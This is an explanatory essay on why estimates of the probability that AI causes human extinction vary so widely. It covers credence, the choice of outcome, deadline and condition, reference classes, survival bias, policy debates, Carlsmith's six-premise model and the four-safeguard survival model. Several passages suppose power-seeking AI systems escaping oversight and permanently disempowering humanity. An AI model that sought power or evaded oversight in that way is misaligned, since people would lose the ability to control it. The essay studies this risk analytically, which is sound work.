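# Why the probability that AI causes human extinction is hard to estimate

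## What does a probability of doom claim?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The term began as half-joking shorthand among AI researchers. Estimates range from well under 1% to nearly 100%, and there is no agreed method for choosing among them.

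Estimates of the probability of doom reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives and a senior Anthropic colleague backed him with a percentage. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also reported figures of 10–20% from the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton's figure is for human extinction, while Amodei's, from 2025, is for things going "really, really badly", so we can't tell from the two numbers which man is more worried.

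### Credence and frequency

An airline's accident rate is a frequency, the number of accidents divided by the number of flights. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and it does not require a count. Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. The coin has already landed, but a person who has not looked is right to be 50% confident of heads, because the 50% describes what that person knows. People can therefore have a credence about an event that can happen only once, such as a particular election or the end of humanity.

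The usual way to measure a credence is with a bet. A person with 10% credence in an event should value a ticket that pays £100 if it happens at about £10. A bet on human extinction wouldn't work, because nobody would be alive to collect, but a comparison can replace it. If extinction by AI seems to someone exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 10 of 100 balls are red, their credence is 10%. The rules of probability limit how this credence can relate to others. For instance, credence in extinction cannot exceed credence in existential catastrophe, because every extinction is an existential catastrophe. But the rules don't determine what credence to start with, so someone at 0.1% and someone at 90% can both obey all of them.

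In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. A P(doom) may be only a guess, but people tend to trust a number more than a verbal judgement because numbers usually come from some tested method. This is a good reason not to defer to the number, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. In *p(doom)* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who dismiss the question as unanswerable confuse what we can know with what is probable.

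Axios compares a 10% P(doom) to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. It adds that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The comparison still has some force, because someone who sincerely believes the risk is 10% has as much reason to stay off the plane as someone who read that figure in an accident table. But new evidence may halve or double an estimate based on a few arguments within a week, while it will hardly change one based on thousands of flights.

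Waiting will not settle much either, because survival is only weak evidence and nobody would be left to check the forecasts after extinction. For example, one forecaster might put the probability of extinction within a decade at 10% and another at 1%. If we trust them equally today and humanity survives the decade, the balance of trust should move only from 50–50 to about 48–52, in favor of the forecaster who said 1%.

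### Four choices inside the number

Anyone who states a P(doom) has chosen an outcome, a deadline, a condition and an assumption about how people will respond, usually without saying so.

The choice of which outcome counts as doom can affect the estimate more than anything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes: the death of every living human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in material comfort, but lose any meaningful influence over the long-term future. An argument for extinction must also explain why nobody, among people scattered across the globe, would survive or adapt. Humans could lose control without going extinct. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* mentions researchers who worry that humans could gradually hand over decisions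 to machines until they no longer understand their own situation, and others who imagine AI systems keeping people as pets.

The same person can give very different probabilities for extinction and permanent disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher on the alignment team of a major laboratory (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend) gave a 25% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2100. Marcus proposed another quantity, p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills 1% or more of the population. Such an incident could be the worst event in history without causing extinction or permanent disempowerment.

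The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids the ambiguity by saying at the outset of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he means extinction by AI and nothing else. He estimates that cutting the probability by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is a thousandth of the world's population, so the estimate holds only if the outcome is everyone's death.

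Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that a forecast needs a deadline as well as a defined event. A reader cannot convert one deadline into another without further assumptions. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% over the next decade would become about 54% by 2100. If nearly all the danger lies in a few years around the arrival of much more capable systems, and those years fall within the decade, the figure for 2100 stays close to 10%. Deadlines are also hard to apply to permanent outcomes, because an observer in 2100 could see that humans had lost control but not that they would never regain it.

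A condition is whatever the speaker takes as given. The probability of doom given superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) leaves out the chance that nobody builds it. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, gave two figures in 2023 that differ because their conditions differ. According to Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023), he put an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10–20%, and doom soon after the arrival of human-level AI at about 50–50.

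A probability of doom also depends on how people respond to the risk. Marcus quotes Katja Grace, a researcher who reached 19% after a long calculation. She added that people could change the inputs by acting differently, for example by putting more effort into understanding how AI systems work internally. Her 19% therefore depends partly on a guess about how much of that effort people will make.

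### One set of beliefs, several answers

Suppose someone gives an 80% probability to superhuman AI by 2100, 20% to a permanent loss of control if such AI is built, and 50% to extinction if control is permanently lost. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that any of these events that happen will happen before 2100, and that AI can cause doom in no other way.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
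|---|---|---|
| If superhuman AI arrives, will humans lose control? | 0.20 | 20% |
| Will humans lose control to AI by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.20 | 16% |
| If superhuman AI arrives, will it cause extinction? | 0.20 × 0.50 | 10% |
| Will AI cause extinction by 2100? | 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.50 | 8% |

The person's beliefs are the same in every row, and a newspaper could fairly print any of the four answers as their P(doom). Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. Someone who thinks that superhuman AI is certain, that loss of control is 8% likely and that extinction would certainly follow would also answer 8% to the last question, but would disagree with the first person about every step.

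### Statements from 2026

Public estimates often include none of this detail. Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, gives Alex Turner's number in the title without an outcome, deadline or condition. Three other statements from the autumn of 2026 are more explicit, though each leaves something unspecified.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate in a post on X replying to Coxon. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post, in which he said that he and others sincerely believe AI "could kill all humans" and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". This is only a lower bound, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%. The word "could" leaves a slight doubt about whether he meant the chance that AI will kill everyone or the chance that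 it will become able to. Most outlets took him to mean the former, which is the natural reading. In a follow-up reported in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he called the risk from current models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Because he stated no condition, his estimate must already include the chance that such a system arrives within the decade, and the probability he gives to extinction if it does arrive must be at least as high.

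In an essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%. This specifies an outcome and a cause but no deadline, and it could mean either "given that such systems come" or "all things considered". His views on timing narrow the gap between the two readings. In a June 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he expected superintelligence within roughly two to three years but allowed that it might take 10 to 20. For someone who thinks its arrival is close to certain, the conditional and unconditional figures are nearly the same. Irving's wording also covers more causes than the version in *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, in which superintelligent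 AI kills all humans. It would include, for example, a war that governments fight over the technology. The summary does preserve his caveat that he claims no precision.

Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, gave the highest of the three figures and qualified it most heavily. El Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات* reports that he, too, posted on X, writing that human extinction in the next few years looked very likely without regulation or a coordinated slowdown among the laboratories. In a reply below the post, he put the chance at about 70% within three years. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* attaches the same condition to the 70% and adds that Williams thought regulation or a slowdown was still quite possible. He didn't put a number on that possibility, so his unconditional P(doom) is unknown and could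 be well below Irving's.

Christiano is the best example, because several of his numbers circulated at once in November 2026, when he was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports a 10% chance of an AI takeover within one year, and nearly 50% within three years if laboratories take no proactive steps. A constant 10% a year would give only 27% over three years. The three-year figure may be higher because he expects the danger to grow, or because of the condition, which EconoTimes attaches only to that figure. In a public lecture he also gave "maybe 20 percent" for a one-year outcome that included being dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage, which is a wider event than takeover. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes that line accurately,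 but opens with a coin toss on a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano's coin flip was for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, and his sentence about it, as quoted, has no one-year limit.

### The baseline problem

Astronomers who find an asteroid that might hit Earth can calculate the chance of impact assuming nobody intervenes. That assumption is clear because deflecting the asteroid would take a separate mission, which somebody either launches or does not. Publishing the result does not change the orbit.

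Forecasts of AI doom lack both advantages. First, publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), an essay sceptical of the alarm. In the same period, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development and politicians began to discuss federal oversight. If Williams's 70% is the risk without a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut it to 10% (a figure chosen only for illustration), then a 20% chance of a slowdown gives an overall risk of 58%. If his warning persuades enough people to raise that chance to 80%, the overall risk falls to 22%. Both figures follow from the same view of the technology, and survival would not show that the 70% was wrong.

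"No mitigation" also has no clear meaning for AI, because making a product controllable is part of making the product. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe it as a key technique behind ChatGPT. It could count as a safety measure or as a way to build a chatbot people will pay for. A baseline that includes it already assumes some mitigation, but without it the baseline describes a system that no company would sell. The same problem applies to the plans Irving attributes to the large developers, such as training models to have a good character and using AI systems to supervise other AI systems. An international pause is easier to separate from ordinary development, so "no pause" is a usable condition, while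 "no proactive steps" is much vaguer.

This matters most when somebody wants to act on a number. Marcus quotes Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student working on such estimates, who says that people in policy care about P(doom) because a higher default value justifies larger sacrifices to reduce it. To decide whether a policy is worth those sacrifices, they need the difference between two conditional probabilities, doom without the policy and doom with it, and a single all-things-considered figure supplies neither. A reader's comment under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out the resulting error. Some optimistic forecasters surely give low numbers because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI, so anyone who cites those numbers as a reason not to regulate is arguing against the measures the forecasters assumed.

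Careful wording can specify the outcome, the deadline, the condition and, with more effort, the assumed response, but researchers still have to estimate the probability. Past cases and established theory may not provide an estimate. Different models give different answers, and some of the quantities in them are unknown or missing. Nobody can list every future that should be assigned some probability, or say how much the number of bad futures should affect the estimate. When researchers ask experts, the wording of the question, the experts' psychology and the choice of whom to ask may all affect the answers, and there is little track record researchers could use to correct them.

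## Can past events or established theory supply the number?

A car insurer estimates a new customer's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, such as those of the same age in the same city. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who had an accident is the base rate. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so forecasters need either a base rate from other kinds of cases or a theory good enough to give an estimate without past cases.

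### The argument against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that neither is available and that governments should therefore leave P(doom) alone. Their argument has five steps:

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by past frequencies, by a theory the sceptic trusts, or by personal judgement.
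2. Nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough to supply a frequency.
3. No theory of technology or politics is good enough to calculate the probability.
4. Judgement cannot fill the gap, because someone with no frequencies and no theory to draw on is guessing.
5. A government owes a justification to the people it restricts, and a guess is not a justification.

Their example of a probability from theory is a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes works out that a man who keeps stealing busts of Napoleon is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six. He can then state the exact odds of catching the man at a stakeout, although he has never seen a crime like it, because the only thing he doesn't know is which bust holds the jewel. Nobody understands the development of AI that well. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must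 match the human brain and then guessing how many computations the brain performs. Even if the assumption and the guess were both right, the result wouldn't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

Judgement is harder to dismiss, since experienced people can know more than they can explain, but they must have learned it from something. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a months-long exercise in late 2022 in which AI experts and practised forecasters tried to persuade one another. They found speculation rather than quantitative models, such as a scenario in which an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track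 record could show which forecaster to trust, and that several pressures probably inflate the estimates.

The fifth step is a political claim, which a reader could reject while accepting the other four. Narayanan and Kapoor base it on the liberal principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would burden companies and users now to avoid a speculative harm later. They do not object to using P(doom) in academic work or in a company's private planning.

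### Why asteroids are different

Asteroid impact is the one existential risk for which they accept a calculated probability. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones, so they can work out how often impacts of each energy occur and extend the trend to higher energies. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose impacts of a certain energy happen once a year, and a tenfold increase in energy makes them five times rarer. An impact with a thousand times that energy would happen about once in 125 years, and one with a million times that energy about once in 16,000 years.

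The calculation also needs a threshold for catastrophe, which is the size of impact that would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long period and ruin agriculture worldwide. Researchers can estimate this size from nuclear weapons tests and some physics.

Extrapolating from a clear trend in plentiful data also requires a reason to expect the trend to continue, which physics provides for asteroids. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries the same method on terrorism, using a catalogue of over 13,000 attacks across 50 years. Attacks become rarer in a regular pattern as the number of deaths rises, and extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The largest death tolls in the data are about 1,000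 times the smallest, and the extrapolation has to cover a further factor of 10 million. The exponent that describes how quickly deadlier attacks become rarer also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over the extrapolated range that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. The same physical laws apply to small and large asteroids and will still apply next century, whereas terrorists change their weapons and aims.

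Even the asteroid calculation gives only the chance of an impact, and titotal sees no reliable way to estimate whether people would deflect the asteroid. The risk from AI depends almost entirely on what people do. A trend fitted to the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and the worry is about much more capable ones.

### Choosing a reference class

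People have proposed several substitutes for the missing cases, including animal extinctions, earlier transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. The table shows roughly what some of these choices would imply.

| Reference class | Record | Implied risk of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from natural causes | About one per million years | 1 in 10,000 per century |
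| Major inventions | None in 1,000 (an assumed count) | About 1 in 1,000 per invention |
| Transformations of the whole economy | None in two (farming and industry) | 1 in 4 per transformation |
| Deadly attacks, extrapolated by size | 13,000 terrorist attacks | 3 in a billion over 50 years |

The natural rate is consistent with *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which puts humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at a few hundred thousand years or more, possibly millions. The figures for inventions and transformations use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case with the outcome and one without it, so that a short record with no catastrophes does not imply zero risk. With two real cases and no extinctions, the rule gives (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%. No industrial accident has come close to killing everyone, so industrial accidents would need the same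 kind of extrapolation as terrorist attacks.

Each class can also be narrowed. If we count only species that had to share their habitat with humans, a much more capable species, the risk looks far higher than 1 in 10,000. Encounters between unequal societies, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, might instead suggest that disempowerment is more likely than extinction, because the defeated society often lost its independence while some of its people survived.

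Some uncertainty of this kind affects every forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of past data might change an estimate of car accident risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. They also quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting and thinks that reference classes help even with events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster considering Greece could look at failed negotiations, countries that withdrew from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. For AI, the possible reference classes give estimates that differ by a factor of millions, and none of them bears on whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

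Averaging the classes' answers would not solve the problem. Giving the 25% answer a weight of even a tenth makes the average at least 2.5%, whatever the other classes imply, and nobody can determine from a frequency whether a tenth is the right weight.

People still have to choose a reference class if they treat their P(doom) as a personal credence. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, including this one. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* applies his argument to AI. Before people can judge how likely extinction is, they have to decide what kind of event it would be, and their answer will depend on whether they see it as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence.

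A base rate can still be a starting point. In the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander starts with the observation that most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low probability for AI. He then raises that probability because AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, but he doesn't claim that counting technologies can show how much to raise it.

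### What survival can show

Alexander also counts the world's having lasted for eons as evidence that the probability is low. But people can only look back on a history they survived. If an earlier catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to include it in the base rate.

The astronomer Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, built a simple model of how far this could mislead us. Let P be the probability that some catastrophe happened during a given stretch of the past, and Q the probability that humans would come through it. Given that humans exist now, the probability that it happened is

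PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In his numerical example, P is the chance, over a million years of human evolution, of an eruption at least as large as that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, and he sets it at 50%. Q is the chance that humans survive such an eruption, which he sets at 10%. Out of 1,000 Earths, 500 would have the eruption, and humans would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 Earths without an eruption gives 550 with people on them, of which only 50, or about 9%, have the eruption in their past. People who estimated the risk directly from their own history would therefore tend to put it at 9% instead of 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no inhabited Earth would have one in its past, however common such catastrophes were.

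One objection is that the model takes P as known, when P is what we want to find out. Suppose we think a 50% risk and a 1% risk are equally plausible, keep Q at 10%, and find no trace of an eruption. An Earth with people and no eruption is about twice as likely under the lower risk (99% against 50%), so our confidence in the lower risk should rise from 50% to 66%. Someone who shares Ćirković's concern can reply that we could not have observed an Earth without people. Among inhabited Earths, 99.9% have no eruption in their past if the risk is 1%, and 91% if it is 50%. Finding no eruption is then nearly as likely under either risk, so our confidence rises only to 52%. The disagreement is about whether our own existence counts as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

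The model covers a single type of event with fixed probabilities. Evidence from elsewhere can avoid the bias because it doesn't depend on human survival. Ćirković mentions the star Tau Ceti, which may have ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun has. Observations like this can show how common impacts are.

Past survival tells us little about the risk from AI for a simpler reason, which is that humans have lived through eruptions and asteroid impacts but never alongside a superintelligence.

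### Should governments use the numbers anyway?

Scott Alexander, defending the use of probabilities for one-off events in Astral Codex Ten, compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has divided into "heads" and "tails". The right probability of heads is 50% in all three cases, even though we know far more about the fair coin, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence. Experts who refuse to give a number still have to choose a word such as "unlikely", which could mean a 5% or a 25% chance of people reaching Mars by 2050. A space agency might plan quite differently for the two.

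Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about the principle, but they object that the numbers for AI lack evidence and that governments may act on them. An official who sees only a 10% figure can't tell whether the forecaster had good reasons for it. Alexander replies that the official should ask the forecaster for those reasons.

Ignorance does not justify a moderate number either. Alexander says that someone with no knowledge should give 50%, but that nobody is in that position. More often, people try to avoid sounding overconfident by never going below a few percent. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and modestly puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

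A product manager at Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, defended using such numbers in policy, arguing that changes in a forecast are informative even when the probability itself is doubtful. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The pooled probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing articles predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is weaker support for forecasts of AI doom, because the Ukraine forecasters could follow reports of troop movements and learned within weeks whether they were right.

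The same defence of forecasting imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises the estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, and the worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs to 10.2%. The sceptic's figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction implies a total of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. This supports using numbers, since nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had moved from "negligible" to "very unlikely". But the sceptic's estimates could still be wrong after they were made consistent.

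Aryeh Englander made a different objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

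The essay's partial answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This may be a reason not to restrict AI until someone justifies doing so. But it can't support the claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely, which is also a claim about the size of an existential risk and needs the same kind of justification.

Governments can do a good deal without agreeing on the probability of extinction. Cosmos Institute points out that they prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. It recommends funding several approaches at once, starting with cheap, reversible measures, and deciding in advance which observable harms would call for further action. This works well for modest commitments. But an international halt to AI development would be expensive and hard to organise, and anyone deciding whether to attempt one needs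 some idea of how much risk would make it worthwhile.

### How much risk would be acceptable?

In a 2025 paper, revised in April 2026, the economists Growiec and Prettner agree that there is no precedent from which to estimate P(doom). They ask instead what probability of doom a benevolent planner, acting for all of humanity, should tolerate in return for the wealth that AI might bring.

In the simplest version, the planner compares two futures. Without AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no risk of extinction. With it, everyone dies immediately with probability p, and otherwise consumption grows by 30% a year for ever. If W₀ is the total wellbeing in the safe future and W₁ the total in the future where AI goes well, the planner is indifferent when

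(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, which gives p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

Death counts as zero wellbeing, and the planner discounts future wellbeing by 3% a year. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, 1.5 on the usual economic scale, the planner should build the AI only if p is below 0.28%. In March 2026, the Metaculus crowd put the risk of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and that forecast includes the possibility that no such system is built.

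This calculation puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build the AI. They would have to show that the risk is below 0.28%, which they can't do if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate it.

However, the threshold is very sensitive to risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1 instead of 1.5, the planner should accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, but only about a 0.001% chance if it is 2. Any value above 1 implies that wellbeing has a ceiling, so even unlimited wealth can add only a finite amount, while extinction removes all of it. At 1 or below there is no ceiling, so enough growth can compensate for an enormous risk.

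The 0.28% also depends on how close people already are to the model's maximum wellbeing. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life in the model is worth no more than death. With risk aversion of 1.5, this puts them at 99.5% of the maximum, so AI could add almost nothing. If people consumed only 100 times that amount, the acceptable risk under the same formula would be about 6%. The economists also urge caution because their measure of risk aversion comes from individuals' choices about their own consumption, and nobody knows whether it applies to a gamble with the whole species.

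The conclusion about spending on safety depends less on these assumptions. Even a planner with risk aversion of 1, who would accept the 45% gamble, would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With the lower starting point of 100, the figure is still about 77%.

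## How much does the answer depend on the model chosen?

With no usable base rate, forecasters who want more than a gut feeling usually split the question into smaller ones, estimate a probability for each and combine the results. The model structure, meaning how they combine the estimates, can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a forecaster is so uncertain that they answer 50% to every smaller question. If extinction requires six things to happen, they get a 1.6% probability of extinction. If it requires four safeguards to fail, they get 6%. If survival requires three things to go right, they get an 87.5% probability of extinction. People have published serious arguments using each of these structures.

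### Six premises that must all hold

The most widely reviewed breakdown is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It considers one kind of catastrophe, in which people lose control of power-seeking AI systems by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

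| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the rows above are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
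| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40% lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaved well in the situations it actually met, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many failures before deployment. He also thought a system could do a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and still be far from controlling everyone on Earth. Increasingly severe accidents might lead to recalls, laws and treaties in time to prevent that.

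In May 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to above 10% without changing the figures for the premises. When he used low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

The 5% is also a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, because it could happen even if some of the six premises were false. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity even with little financial incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong people too much power, so the total is not his P(doom) from all causes.

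The first premise is the easiest to update. Anyone who is now certain of it can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the total to about 8% if the other five numbers stay the same.

### The same premises with other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy asked for outside reviews of the report, and twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities, half of them 2% or less. The lowest was 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The highest was above 77%, nearly four million times as large, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. Soares's review, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, uses a shorter version of the argument with three premises, but his quick answers to the report's six premises still gave 69%.

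| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Hard to align | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
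| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Modest disagreements about individual premises grow quickly when people multiply the probabilities. Garfinkel and Lifland never differ by more than a factor of five on a single premise, but Lifland's total is about 74 times as high as Garfinkel's. As titotal notes, if several inputs contain independent errors, their product tends to spread over many orders of magnitude. We should therefore expect this method to produce widely scattered estimates.

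Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because of two answers, 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for disempowerment. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% would raise the total to 0.7%. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at 2% but disagree about almost everything else. Wallace doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070 but expects enormous damage if the earlier premises hold, and the engineer thinks the opposite on both points.

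These people all worked from the same list of premises but reached different answers, so sharing a structure doesn't ensure agreement. For anyone with strong opinions about the premises, the structure may matter less than the numbers they put in.

### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four main ways:

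- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some extremely powerful systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

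They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and AI destroys humanity only if the holes line up and all four fail. To estimate P(doom), they multiply the probabilities that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows five imaginary forecasters' estimates of how likely each safeguard is to work, and the resulting P(doom).

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
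|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each way of surviving, and ends up with a P(doom) 6,561 times lower. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each way a 5% to 25% chance, and reports a P(doom) of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. A P(doom) of 24% would require a 30% chance for each way.

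Cappelen and colleagues conclude that P(doom) is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will prevent extremely powerful AI. To keep P(doom) below 5%, that person must believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working in the remaining 20% of cases. Cappelen and colleagues think such confidence is hard to justify, because companies and governments are racing one another, AI systems will compete with people for resources, and every safety method depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch.

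But 75% isn't an extreme opinion. Carlsmith wrote his report because the risk worried him, and his numbers imply about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe once APS systems are possible and there are strong incentives to build them.

Some of this difference arises because Carlsmith considers the risk up to 2070, while the philosophers consider the next few thousand years. At a constant yearly risk of 0.1%, oversight would have about a 4% chance of failing fatally by 2070 and a 95% chance over 3,000 years. The philosophers also count misuse of AI by terrorists, which Carlsmith leaves out. It is therefore a coincidence that his 5% is close to the moderate optimist's 6.25%.

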